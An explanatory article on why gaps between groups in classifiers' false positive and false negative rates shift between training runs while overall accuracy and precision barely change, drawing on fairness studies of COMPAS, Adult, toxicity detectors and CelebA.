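# Why group gaps in false positive and false negative rates change between training runs while accuracy and precision barely move

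## Error rates, precision and the gap between groups

A binary classifier is a model that sorts cases into two classes, such as toxic and harmless comments, or defendants who will and will not be arrested again. Developers usually judge such a model by its accuracy, the share of cases it gets right. Researchers in algorithmic fairness also compare how often it errs on members of different groups. Training involves chance (the order of the examples, the starting values of the parameters, the sample of data available), so two training runs of the same procedure generally produce different models. These models are often almost equally accurate, even though the gap in error rates between groups differs in size or direction.

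In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) found this pattern in language models they trained to detect toxic text. In one case, they trained DeBERTa-large, a model with 400 million parameters, on HateXplain, a collection of posts from Twitter and the similar site Gab. They compared its errors on posts that mention religion with its errors on posts that do not. Across runs that differed only in the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training, balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracy on toxic posts and on harmless ones) stayed between 0.79 and 0.80. The equalized odds difference, which measures how unequally the errors fall on the two sets of posts, ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. A team that trained only once could have had one of the better models in the study on this measure or one of the worst, and could not have told which from the balanced accuracy.

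Gaps between groups also change between training runs in newer models. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, found that when two systems are each trained once, their normalised gaps between ethnic groups must differ by more than 0.30 before the difference exceeds what a change of seed produces. This threshold is rough because it is based on only six runs.

### The four cells of the confusion matrix

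Comparing a classifier's labels with the truth puts every case into one of four cells, which together form the *confusion matrix*. A true positive (TP) is a positive case that the classifier labels positive, and a false negative (FN) is a positive case that it labels negative. A false positive (FP) is a negative case that it labels positive, and a true negative (TN) is a negative case that it labels negative. Positive cases are the ones the classifier is meant to detect, so for a toxicity detector they are the toxic posts. A missed toxic post may leave people feeling threatened, as Baldini and colleagues point out, while labeling a harmless post toxic can amount to censorship.

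All the rates that matter below come from these four counts, and they differ mainly in whom they count in the denominator.

| Metric | Formula | Who stands in the denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN) | everyone |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | people who are truly negative |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (FN + TP) | people who are truly positive |
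| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | people whom the classifier labels positive |
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN) | everyone |

The base rate is a property of the group and does not depend on the classifier. Many papers report the true positive rate (TPR), which is 1 − FNR.

On a fixed test set, retraining cannot change who is truly positive or truly negative, so the denominators of FPR and FNR stay the same and only their numerators change. Precision's denominator can also change, because a new model predicts positive for a different set of people.

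### An example with 10,000 people

Suppose a test set holds 8,000 people from group A and 2,000 from group B, and one trained classifier produces these results:

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Truly positive | 2,400 | 400 | 2,800 |
| – caught (TP) | 1,680 | 240 | 1,920 |
| – missed (FN) | 720 | 160 | 880 |
| Truly negative | 5,600 | 1,600 | 7,200 |
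| – false alarms (FP) | 560 | 160 | 720 |
| – correctly negative (TN) | 5,040 | 1,440 | 6,480 |
| Base rate | 30% | 20% | 28% |
| Accuracy | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| FPR | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| FNR | 30% | 40% | 31.4% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% | 72.7% |
| Share labelled positive | 28% | 20% | 26.4% |

For group B, accuracy is (240 + 1,440) / 2,000 = 84%, FNR is 160 / 400 = 40%, and precision is 240 / (240 + 160) = 60%. Overall precision is close to group A's because 2,240 of the 2,640 people with a positive label are in group A.

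Accuracy is the same in both groups, yet the classifier misses four in ten of group B's positives and only three in ten of group A's. The explanation lies in a formula that appears in *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (2026):

accuracy = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × (1 − FPR)

For group A this gives 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.84, and for group B 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.84. Group B has the higher miss rate but fewer positives to miss, and in this example the two effects cancel exactly. If group B's FNR fell to 30%, both groups would have identical error rates, but group B's accuracy would rise to 86%, two points above group A's. With equal error rates, the accuracy gap equals the difference in base rates multiplied by (TPR + FPR − 1), here −0.1 × −0.2 = 0.02. So we can't infer from the groups' accuracies whether their error rates are equal.

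### Signed gaps, absolute gaps and their summaries

An *error-rate gap* is one group's FPR or FNR minus the other's. In the example, subtracting group A's value from group B's gives an FNR gap of +10 percentage points, an FPR gap of zero, a precision gap of −15 points and an accuracy gap of zero.

The *absolute gap* drops the sign, so it can hide changes between runs. If the FNR gap moves from +5 points to −5, the group with more misses has changed, but the absolute gap is 5 points both times. Studies with more than two groups often subtract the smallest group rate from the largest, as *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) does for face images. That difference can never be negative, and it can stay the same even when a different group now has the worst rate.

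Two common summaries combine both error rates into one number. *Average odds* is the mean of the absolute TPR gap and the absolute FPR gap, and the *equalized odds difference* is the larger of the two. The TPR gap is the FNR gap with its sign reversed, so their absolute values are equal. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (Ganesh, Chang and colleagues, 2023) uses average odds as its main fairness measure. Baldini and colleagues chose the equalized odds difference to emphasize the worse discrepancy, and *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to the open-source fairness toolkit Fairlearn, defines it the same way. In the example, average odds is (10 + 0) / 2 = 5 points and the equalized odds difference is 10 points, so comparing figures across studies requires knowing which summary each used. Neither summary shows which group fared worse, or whether the gap came from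 misses or false alarms. The range of 0.11 to 0.30 for DeBERTa-large could involve misses in one run and false alarms in another.

### Three parity criteria

A gap of zero is the target of a *parity criterion*, and three of them matter here.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed *equalized odds*: FPR and FNR must each be equal across groups. In symbols, with Ŷ for the classifier's label, Y for the truth and G for the group,

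Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = A, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = B, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

*Predictive parity* requires equal precision across groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that it generally conflicts with equalized odds when base rates differ, because the base rate and the two error rates together determine precision. *Demographic parity* requires the classifier to label the same share of each group positive, regardless of the true labels. Hardt and colleagues objected that even a perfect classifier would fail it whenever base rates differ. In the example, a perfect classifier would label 30% of group A and 20% of group B positive.

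The imperfect classifier in the example fails all three criteria, with absolute gaps of 10 points in FNR, 15 in precision and 8 in the share labelled positive. The last of these, the demographic parity gap, cannot substitute for an error-rate gap. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) derives the share labelled positive as base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR. A change in one term can offset a change in the other, so a shrinking demographic parity gap does not determine even the sign of the TPR gap.

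Hardt and colleagues stated their criterion for a known population. They set finite samples aside, arguing that the few quantities involved can be estimated very accurately when groups and outcomes are reasonably well balanced. In the example, they are not well balanced, because group B's positives are only 4% of the test set. An auditor who measures a gap on a finite test set therefore has to account for two sources of variation. *Sampling noise* is the difference between a model's measured rate and its rate in the whole population. *Run-to-run variation* is the change in the measured rate, on a fixed test set, caused by training a different model.

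In *From Fragile to Certified*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) compared retraining a model with only remeasuring it. In one procedure, they drew 1,000 data points, retrained the model and computed its fairness, repeating this 10,000 times. In the other, they trained the model once and redrew only the 1,000 points used to measure fairness. Fairness varied considerably, so a change in a gap may not reflect a change in the model. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) distinguish a single model's false positive rate for a group from that of the whole training procedure, taken over all the models it could have produced.

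### COMPAS and Adult

This research often uses two datasets. One is COMPAS, named after a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. It combines the tool's scores from Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 with criminal records that the news organisation ProPublica collected. Researchers use the dataset to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years, usually comparing Black and white defendants.

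Adult contains 48,842 records from a 1994 US census survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) criticised that threshold as unusually high, especially for women and Black people, and introduced newer census datasets to replace Adult.

Fabris and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), counted 118 uses of Adult and 81 of COMPAS in fairness research from 2014 to mid-2021, more than for any other dataset. They also advised scepticism towards sweeping real-world claims based on either. In COMPAS, for instance, "truly positive" means that the police arrested someone again, not necessarily that the person committed a new offence. Barenstein, in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), also found a data processing error that had raised the base rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorted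 precision but had little effect on FPR, FNR or accuracy.

### Comparing like with like

"Accuracy is stable but the gap is not" can mean that either overall accuracy or the accuracy gap between groups is stable while the error-rate gap changes. The same claim about precision can refer to overall precision or the precision gap. Evidence for one of these four claims may not settle the others.

A small change to the example shows how they differ. Suppose a retrained model misses 200 of group B's positives instead of 160 and labels everyone else as before.

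| Quantity | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 84.0% | 83.6% | −0.4 |
| Accuracy gap (B − A) | 0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Overall precision | 72.7% | 72.3% | −0.4 |
| Precision gap (B − A) | −15.0 | −19.4 | −4.4 |
| FNR gap (B − A) | +10.0 | +20.0 | +10.0 |

The FNR gap moves 25 times as far as overall accuracy, and that factor is the product of two fives. Overall accuracy spreads the 40 extra errors over 10,000 people, and the accuracy gap spreads them over the 2,000 in group B. This first factor of five has nothing to do with error rates; it comes from setting an overall figure beside a group figure. The FNR gap then spreads the same errors over group B's 400 positives, and only this second factor belongs to the like-for-like comparison of one gap with another. (Errors can also change places in such a way that overall accuracy does not move at all.)

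Much of the published evidence compares an overall figure with a gap between groups. Baldini and colleagues plotted overall balanced accuracy against the equalized odds difference. Ganesh and colleagues contrasted a wide spread in average odds with a narrow spread in the overall F1 score, which combines precision and TPR. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, start from the observation that retrained models can match in predictive performance and still differ materially in the gap between groups' selection rates. This is the relevant comparison for a developer who picks models by overall accuracy, because that choice leaves the gap uncontrolled. But it cannot establish that error-rate gaps vary more between training runs than accuracy gaps or precision gaps do.

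A model can have high accuracy within a group even when its FNR for that group is also high. Ding and colleagues report that a standard logistic regression on the Adult dataset reaches 85% accuracy overall and 92.7% for women. But only about 11% of women in the dataset earned more than $50,000, so a model that labelled every woman a low earner would be right about 89% of the time for women, with an FNR of 100%.

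ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives counts for Black and white defendants scored by COMPAS. If every score above "low" is treated as a positive label, accuracy is 3.2 points lower for Black defendants than for white defendants, and precision is 3.8 points higher. The false positive rate is 21.4 points higher for Black defendants, and the false negative rate is 19.7 points lower. The error-rate gaps are at least five times as large as the gaps in accuracy and precision. These figures describe one fixed tool, though, and a larger gap does not necessarily vary more between training runs.

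## What happens when the training data change slightly

A training set is usually one of many samples that a developer could have collected. Researchers measure how much a gap between groups depends on that sample by retraining the same type of model on altered data and comparing the results. In 2023, Cooper and colleagues did this with several million models trained on COMPAS, Adult and other datasets.

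They first set aside between 20% and 30% of the records as a test set. From the remaining records they drew a new training set by bootstrapping (sampling with replacement) and trained a model on it. They did this 101 times and ran all 101 models on the same test set. They then repeated the whole procedure with new splits of the data into training and test records, for ten splits in all on COMPAS and Adult. They kept each model type's settings fixed so that differences between models would come from the training data.

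A bootstrapped training set differs considerably from the original. In n draws with replacement from n records, each record has a (1 − 1/n)^n chance of never being drawn, or about 37%. The version of COMPAS in this study has 6,167 defendants, so each training set left out roughly 1,600 to 1,800 of the people available for training and included others more than once. Bootstrapping simulates collecting a new sample of the same size, which is a bigger change than editing a few records.

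To measure how much the models disagree about a single person, Cooper and colleagues define *self-consistency*, the probability that two models from the same procedure give that person the same label. If B₀ of the B models predict negative and B₁ predict positive, the estimate is

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

The score equals 1 when all models predict the same label and about 0.5 when they split evenly. With random forests (models that combine many decision trees) on COMPAS, about half of the defendants in the test set scored below 0.7, meaning at least 19 of the 101 models predicted the opposite label from the majority. Nearly a quarter of defendants scored about 0.5, so the choice of training sample effectively determined their label.

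### Which people the published rates count

Cooper and colleagues define FPR and FNR in the usual way, as shares of the truly negative and the truly positive, but the numbers in their tables can't be those rates. A group's overall error rate is a weighted average of its FPR and FNR, so it has to lie between them. For one random forest on COMPAS, however, the table lists an error rate of 0.395 for non-white defendants, with a "false positive rate" of 0.201 and a "false negative rate" of 0.193. The two add up to the error rate, within rounding, as they would if both were shares of everyone in the group. The same is true in the version published in 2024, where 17.3% and 19.3% add up to an error rate of 36.6%.

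The tables can also be used to confirm this reading, because they list the share of each group that the models label positive. Subtracting the false positives from that share and adding the false negatives should give the group's base rate, which can't depend on the model. For non-white defendants, the result is 48.9% with logistic regression and 49.0% with both decision trees and random forests. For white defendants, it is 38.9%, 38.8% and 38.9%, in the same order. On Adult, the same calculation gives about 11% for women, which matches the known share of high earners among women in that dataset.

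Using the right denominators changes the results. The COMPAS rows below are averages over 100,100 logistic regressions (1,001 bootstrapped training sets on each of 100 splits), and the Adult rows are averages over random forests.

| Group | False positives, share of group | FPR | False negatives, share of group | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, non-white | 14.8% | 29% | 18.5% | 38% |
| COMPAS, white | 12.5% | 20% | 20.7% | 53% |
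| Adult, women | 3.7% | 4% | 5.3% | 46% |
| Adult, men | 9.7% | 14% | 11.6% | 37% |

On COMPAS, the published figures for the two groups differ by about 2 points for each type of error. But the FPRs differ by about 9 points and the FNRs by about 15, in the same directions that ProPublica found for the COMPAS tool itself. These gaps undermine the conclusion that the average model on COMPAS is close to fair, at least if fairness means equalized odds. Average accuracy differs between the groups by at most 0.1 points.

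On Adult, the direction of the false negative gap depends on the denominator. As a share of everyone in each group, men have more false negatives, as Cooper and colleagues report. Among people who actually earn more than $50,000, the forests miss women more often than men. The results differ because men in this dataset are almost three times as likely as women to earn that much, so a larger share of men can be false negatives.

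### How far the gap moves between models

Cooper and colleagues list the most extreme cases among 1,010 random forests trained on COMPAS. In run 757, 20.1% of non-white defendants and 10.1% of white defendants were false positives. In run 639, the figures were 17.4% and 21.2%. The two forests were almost equally accurate (63.1% and 64.0%), but they differed in which group had the higher share of false positives.

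With the right denominators, the gap still changes a lot between runs, but it no longer reverses. With base rates of 49% for non-white defendants and 39% for white defendants, run 757 has FPRs of about 39% and 17% respectively, and run 639 has about 34% and 35%. The gap is therefore 23 points in the first run and roughly zero in the second. Of all the forests, runs 639, 807 and 543 had the largest excess of false positives among white defendants, and in all three the two groups' FPRs are about equal. The three forests with the largest excess of false negatives among non-white defendants also have nearly equal FNRs. The forests on these lists show that the gap can grow or vanish, but they provide no good evidence that it changes sign.

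Another problem with comparing runs 757 and 639 is that they come from different splits, so their test sets differ as well as their training data. The split seems to matter a great deal. The three forests with the largest excess of false positives among non-white defendants all come from split 8, and the three with the largest excess of total errors among white defendants all come from split 5. With ten splits, this pattern would be unlikely if the split made no difference.

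Runs 543 and 506 are more informative because both belong to split 6, so they made predictions for the same defendants. The table below shows all four runs. Gaps are non-white minus white, in percentage points, and everything except accuracy is estimated from the average base rates. A group's precision is its true positives (its base rate minus its false negatives) divided by the sum of its true and false positives.

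| | Run 757 | Run 639 | Run 543 | Run 506 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Overall accuracy | 63.1% | 64.0% | 64.2% | 63.3% |
| Overall precision | 60% | 60% | 62% | 60% |
| Accuracy gap | −7.7 | +2.4 | +1.9 | −5.4 |
| Precision gap | −3 | +13 | +14 | +4 |
| FPR gap | +23 | −1 | 0 | +8 |
| FNR gap | −17 | −6 | −8 | −1 |

Between runs 543 and 506, overall accuracy changes by 0.9 points and overall precision by less than 2. The gaps between groups change more, by about 8 points for FPR, 7 for FNR, 7 for accuracy and 10 for precision. In this pair, accuracy and precision are therefore stable only as overall figures, and their group gaps change about as much as the error-rate gaps do.

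In the raw shares, run 506 has more errors of both types on non-white defendants than run 543, and fewer of both types on white defendants. These differences change every gap but nearly cancel out in the overall figures.

Two forests are too few to show how the gaps usually behave, and these two overstate the ordinary variation because they come from lists of extreme cases. Cooper and colleagues picked the runs for their unequal false positives and false negatives, which should, if anything, exaggerate the changes in the error-rate gaps, yet the precision gap changed more.

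The 100,100 logistic regressions also show a wide range of disparities in both directions, with a skew towards more false positives among non-white defendants. These disparities are again measured as shares of the whole group, so their directions don't carry over to FPR. Cooper and colleagues found that the 100 models with the lowest error were closer to parity on average. This doesn't show that choosing the most accurate model also helps with fairness, because the models were evaluated on 100 different test sets, and selecting for low error partly selects for easier test sets.

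### Model type, dataset size and tuning

How much a new training sample matters depends heavily on the type of model. Cooper and colleagues count the people whose self-consistency falls below 0.75, which means that at least 15 of the 101 models give them a different prediction from the majority. The table gives the share of such people in each of the two groups they compared.

| Dataset | Records | Groups | Logistic regression | Decision trees | Random forests |
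|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,167 | non-white / white | 23% / 22% | 62% / 64% | 54% / 54% |
| Adult | 30,162 | women / men | 2% / 4% | 18% / 38% | 11% / 28% |
| Texas mortgages, 2017 | 576,978 | women / men | 1% / 1% | 36% / 34% | 28% / 27% |

Logistic regression becomes very stable as the dataset grows. With decision trees, about a third of applicants still get a label that depends noticeably on the training sample, even in a dataset of more than half a million mortgage applications. On the Adult dataset, men are about twice as likely as women to have an unstable label. All of these are fairly simple models fitted to tables of personal records, so the percentages can't be applied to language models used as classifiers.

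South German Credit is one of the smaller datasets, with only 690 usable records. Cooper and colleagues trained 1,001,000 random forests on it, and the error rate had a standard deviation of 6.4 points for women and 2.3 for men. They concluded that the dataset is too small to generalize from reliably.

Part of the instability may come from poorly tuned models. In *A Comparative Study of Fairness-Enhancing Interventions in Machine Learning*, Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2019) took algorithms designed to reduce group gaps and tested them on several random splits of the same data. They found that the results varied with the split. Schelter, He and colleagues (2020) replied in *FairPrep* that much of this variability could come from not tuning hyperparameters, which are settings such as how deep a decision tree may grow. An untuned model can fit the peculiarities of its training sample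 too closely, so that a new sample changes it a lot.

This objection partly applies to the COMPAS results too. Cooper and colleagues validated their settings beforehand but kept them fixed for every new training set. Their random forests reached an accuracy in the mid-90s on the training data but only about 63% on the test data, which suggests they fit the training data closely. The logistic regressions, with training accuracy in the low 70s and test accuracy of 67%, gave far more consistent labels. A team that tunes its models should therefore expect less variation than the forests show, but still some, given the range across the logistic regressions.

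### A more stable model can have a larger gap

Unstable predictions make the gap vary, but stabilizing them can widen it. To stabilize predictions, Cooper and colleagues combined 51 models into one by majority vote, built 101 such combinations, and gave a person a label only if the combinations agreed enough. On COMPAS, this lowered the error rate for both groups. But with the denominators corrected, the FPR gap for random forests rose from about 9 points to 13, and the FNR gap widened from about −12 to −17. The gaps grew similarly for decision trees. For logistic regression, which was more stable to begin with, they changed by only a point or two.

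A simple model explains why this can happen. Suppose a share q of a classifier's labels in every group are coin flips. A coin flip has an FPR and an FNR of 50% whatever the group, so each group's rate becomes

new rate = (1 − q) × old rate + q × 50%,

and the gap between groups shrinks by the factor (1 − q). Arbitrary labels pull both groups towards the same bad error rate.

We can check this against the COMPAS forests. Nearly a quarter of defendants had effectively arbitrary labels, so we set q to 25% and start from the error rates of the combined forests.

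| | Combined forests | With 25% coin flips | Single forests, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR, non-white | 30.2% | 35.2% | 35.3% |
| FPR, white | 17.3% | 25.5% | 26.2% |
| FNR, non-white | 34.2% | 38.2% | 38.8% |
| FNR, white | 51.2% | 50.9% | 51.2% |

The prediction is within a percentage point in all four rows. The mechanism looks right, but I wouldn't rely on how close the match is, because the combined forests also left about 11% of defendants unlabeled.

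This also fits *On Fairness and Stability* (2023), which examines how the variance of a model's predictions under retraining relates to group fairness. For models with reasonably high accuracy, variance could improve both parity and overall accuracy. For instance, a decision tree on COMPAS lost stability but gained parity. XGBoost, which builds many small trees in sequence, had low accuracy on COMPAS, and making it more stable removed any such benefit and led to an unfair model.

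Averaging many models makes the gap reproducible but does not necessarily shrink it. On COMPAS, the averaged model's gap is larger than the one a typical single forest would have shown.

### Choices made before training

Data also change when researchers clean them, so two teams that name the same dataset may have trained on different records. In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) reviewed 280 experiments in 142 fairness publications to see how common this is. Of the publications on COMPAS, 59 gave enough detail to reconstruct how they handled race, and these used eight different strategies. Only one kept the data as they were, while 38 dropped some racial groups and 20 merged them. Fifty-three ended up with just two groups.

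To measure the consequences, Simson and colleagues used Bank, a dataset of telemarketing calls by a Portuguese bank, where the task is to predict whether a client will sign up for a term deposit. Nine publications had used Bank in seven ways, which differed in the version of the dataset, the protected attribute (age, job or marital status) and how people were grouped by that attribute. Simson and colleagues recreated all seven scenarios and trained 13 models in each, averaging over ten splits. They ranked the models separately by F1 score and by equalized odds difference, and checked whether the rankings agreed across scenarios.

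Model rankings by F1 largely agreed across scenarios, with a mean rank correlation of 0.747, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. For rankings by equalized odds difference, the mean correlation was 0.04. In one comparison, the second-best model on this measure under one scenario was the second-worst under another. When Simson and colleagues repeated the exercise with the fairness algorithms that Friedler and colleagues had tested, the fairness rankings were again unstable.

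The contrast between 0.747 and 0.04 is striking, but several things contribute to it besides the fragility of error-rate gaps:

- The scenarios change who is in the groups. A model's gap between younger and older clients has no particular reason to predict its gap between married and unmarried ones. F1 ignores the groups, so this change affects it much less.
- F1 is an overall figure and the equalized odds difference is a gap. The experiment has no ranking by the gap in F1, accuracy or precision, which would be the like-for-like comparison.
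- The models were easier to tell apart on F1. Within a scenario, the best and worst models differed by 0.20 on average in F1 and by only 0.10 in equalized odds difference. When models lie close together, small disturbances are enough to reorder them.

Given this result, someone who picks the fairest of several models on one version of a dataset has little reason to expect it to be the fairest on another version.

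Sometimes the processing is mistaken. Ten of the 22 publications that used German Credit claimed to extract each applicant's sex from a column that doesn't contain it. One code in that column covers both single men and women who are not single. Cooper and colleagues avoided the error by dropping everyone with that code. This is defensible, but it removed 310 of the 1,000 applicants and left only single women and men who are not single, so the gap they measured on this dataset is between those two groups.

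### Removing one person, or a chosen few

Leaving out one record is the smallest possible change to a training set. Black and Fredrikson (2021) studied its effects in *Leave-One-Out Unfairness*. They call a model leave-one-out unfair if its prediction for one person is likely to change when another person is added to or removed from the training data. They found this behavior in deep neural networks on real data, even when the networks generalize well. They were concerned with arbitrary decisions about individuals, and changes in individual predictions don't necessarily change a group's error rates. If one member of a group becomes a false positive and another stops being one, the group's FPR stays the same.

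The effect on the gap becomes easier to analyze if training changes smoothly with the data, as it does in logistic regression. Let θ be the fitted parameters, ℓᵢ the loss on record i, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Leaving out record i moves the parameters by approximately

(1/n) H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ.

If Δ(θ) is a smooth stand-in for the gap between groups, the gap then changes by approximately

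(1/n) ∇Δ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ.

This number can be positive or negative, and the factor 1/n makes it small for most records in a large dataset. A developer can compute it for every record without retraining, then look for the records whose removal would narrow the gap.

*Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) estimated each training record's influence on a fairness metric, then adjusted the model as if a selected set of records had been dropped. The fairness metric improved drastically, with no substantial loss of predictive performance. Random resampling removes both records that widen the gap and records that narrow it, so many of their effects cancel. When the records are selected to move the gap in one direction, their effects add up, so the gap can change a lot while accuracy barely changes.

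## What happens when only the randomness of training changes

A team can keep every training record and still get a different gap the next time it trains, as happened with the toxicity detectors of Baldini and colleagues. The seed they changed controlled two things at once: the order in which the model saw the posts, and the starting values of its last layers. Finding out which of the two matters means varying one and holding the other fixed. A neural network usually has four sources of randomness:

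- Initial weights: training starts from random parameter values.
- Data order: the network adjusts its parameters after each small batch of examples, and the software reshuffles the examples before every epoch (one pass through the training data).
- Random layers and augmentation: dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each step, and augmentation randomly crops or flips training images.
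- Hardware and software: computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and a graphics processor that adds many numbers in parallel doesn't always add them in the same order.

Setting a seed fixes the first three but not the last. Neural networks can end training with many different sets of weights, but models whose loss has a single lowest point, such as regularized logistic regression, largely avoid the problem because every run ends with nearly the same weights. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) reports that repeated training of a regularized linear model on images gave accuracies with a standard deviation below 0.01 points.

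### Initial weights and data order

In 2023, Ganesh and colleagues separated the effects of the two main sources of randomness in training, the initial weights and the order of the data. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 64 units on ACSIncome, one of the census datasets that Ding and colleagues introduced to replace Adult, and compared the networks' errors on women and men. They kept the same split into training and test data throughout, and trained 50 models with both sources varying, 50 with only the initial weights varying and 50 with only the data order varying.

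After 300 epochs, average odds varied about as much when only the data order changed between runs as when both the data order and the initial weights changed. When only the initial weights changed, most of the variation disappeared.

They also tracked average odds from epoch 100 to epoch 300 in each run and correlated the curves for every pair of runs. Two runs with the same data order train on the same sequence of batches in each epoch, and that sequence changes from one epoch to the next. The table gives the average correlations, including those for two other datasets, ACSEmployment (also census data) and CelebA (celebrity photographs).

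| Dataset and measure | Same data order, different initial weights | Same initial weights, different data order |
|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome, average odds | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| ACSIncome, TPR gap | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| ACSEmployment, average odds | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| CelebA, average odds | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| ACSIncome, average odds, 30% dropout | 0.80 | 0.13 |

With a shared data order, the gap rises and falls almost in step across runs. Shared initial weights leave the curves practically unrelated.

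### Why the last batches matter most

The gap also changed a lot from one epoch to the next within a single run, long after accuracy had settled, which suggested that the most recent batches determine it. To test this, Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 checkpoints (saved states of a model) from different runs and epochs and trained them all further on the same sequence of batches. As the checkpoints trained on more of these batches, their gaps moved closer together, and did so quickly compared with a full epoch of 1,070 batches. The gaps moved towards a small value when the batches came from the end of an epoch that had left another model with a small gap, and towards a large value when that epoch had left a large gap.

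A one-parameter version of training shows how this can happen. Let θ be the parameter's distance from its best value, h the curvature of the loss, and η the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. A batch gives the correct gradient hθ plus an error ε, because it is only a sample of the data. Each step then gives

θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηh)θₜ − ηεₜ,

and after T steps

θ_T = (1 − ηh)^T θ₀ − η Σₖ (1 − ηh)^k ε₍T−1−k₎, with k running from 0 to T − 1.

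The first term carries the initial weights, and it shrinks with every step. In the sum, the error from a batch k steps before the last one is multiplied by (1 − ηh)^k. If ηh is 0.01, this factor is 37% for a batch 100 steps back and less than 0.01% for one 1,000 steps back. Two runs that share their last thousand batches therefore end with almost the same weights, wherever they started. The errors never average out completely, because each batch adds a new one. Their effect grows with η, so lowering the learning rate towards the end of training should make the gap steadier.

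A developer could also widen or narrow group gaps by choosing the order of the training data. Ganesh and colleagues trained finished models for one more epoch on the same data, ordered so that the final batches held equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women. This reduced average odds about as well as established methods for narrowing group gaps. When the final batches instead held one high-earning woman for every three low-earning women, the gap became larger than under ordinary training. Overall performance changed little in either case. Because the dataset itself stays the same, an auditor who inspected only the data would not detect the reordering.

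### Using the epochs of one run in place of many runs

If the gap depends mostly on the last epoch's shuffle, the epochs of a single run should resemble the endpoints of many separate runs. Ganesh and colleagues compared average odds at the end of 200 runs with average odds at epochs 100 to 300 of one run. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the two distributions was 0.07. This means that, for any threshold, the share of values below it differed by at most 7 percentage points. The test's p-value was 0.712, so it found no evidence of a difference. (The paper reads this as the probability that the two distributions are the same, which a p-value does not give.)

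The shortcut of evaluating 50 epochs of one run takes about a fiftieth of the computation of 50 runs, but it relies on a long stretch of training after accuracy has settled, at a learning rate that keeps the weights changing. Developers often fine-tune a large pretrained model for only one to three epochs, so they have no comparable stretch to sample. The shortcut also needs checking on larger networks, where the influence of the initial weights may not fade as it does in the one-parameter version.

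### Whose predictions are least settled

On ACSIncome, Ganesh and colleagues counted the people whose predicted label changed at least once after epoch 100. High-earning women were the smallest of the four cells formed by sex and income, and the share of them whose label changed was almost twice that of any other cell. Across the four cells, the smaller the cell, the larger the share. Two methods of estimating a network's uncertainty about each prediction showed the same pattern. Every label change for a high-earning woman affects the FNR for women, so instability in this one cell is enough to change the FNR gap between women and men.

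Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured how such instability affects group error rates in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, ten times on CelebA with all sources of randomness active. The counts match the dataset's blond-hair label, so a false negative is a blond person whom the network labels as not blond. The table gives standard deviations across the ten runs in percentage points, with each one's ratio to the standard deviation for everyone in brackets.

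| Group | Positive training examples | Share of the group | Accuracy | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 24,267 | 15% | 0.045 | 0.077 | 0.537 |
| Men | 1,387 | 2% | 0.049 (1.07) | 0.039 (0.50) | 2.475 (4.60) |
| Women | 22,880 | 24% | 0.062 (1.36) | 0.133 (1.71) | 0.527 (0.98) |
| Older people | 4,037 | 11% | 0.151 (3.31) | 0.122 (1.57) | 0.815 (1.51) |
| Younger people | 20,230 | 16% | 0.050 (1.10) | 0.077 (1.00) | 0.585 (1.08) |

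For men, accuracy varied about as much as it did for everyone, the false positive rate varied half as much, and the false negative rate varied 4.6 times as much. An auditor who looked only at accuracy and false positive rates would have judged the model unusually stable for men.

The standard deviation of a gap between two groups can't be smaller than the difference of the groups' standard deviations, or larger than their sum. From these figures, the standard deviation of the gap between men and women was therefore at least 1.9 points for FNR and at most 0.11 points for accuracy. The FNR gap varied at least 17 times as much as the accuracy gap, however the errors on the two groups were related. The standard deviation of the FPR gap was between 0.09 and 0.17 points, so we can't tell whether it varied more than the accuracy gap. Between older and younger people, the FNR gap varied at least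 slightly more than the accuracy gap, but the data don't show that it varied much more.

Zhuang and colleagues attribute the instability to under-representation, as Ganesh and colleagues do. A batch of 128 images contains on average 18 blond women but only one blond man, and about a third of batches contain no blond man. What the network learns about blond men therefore depends on a few scattered examples and on when they appear.

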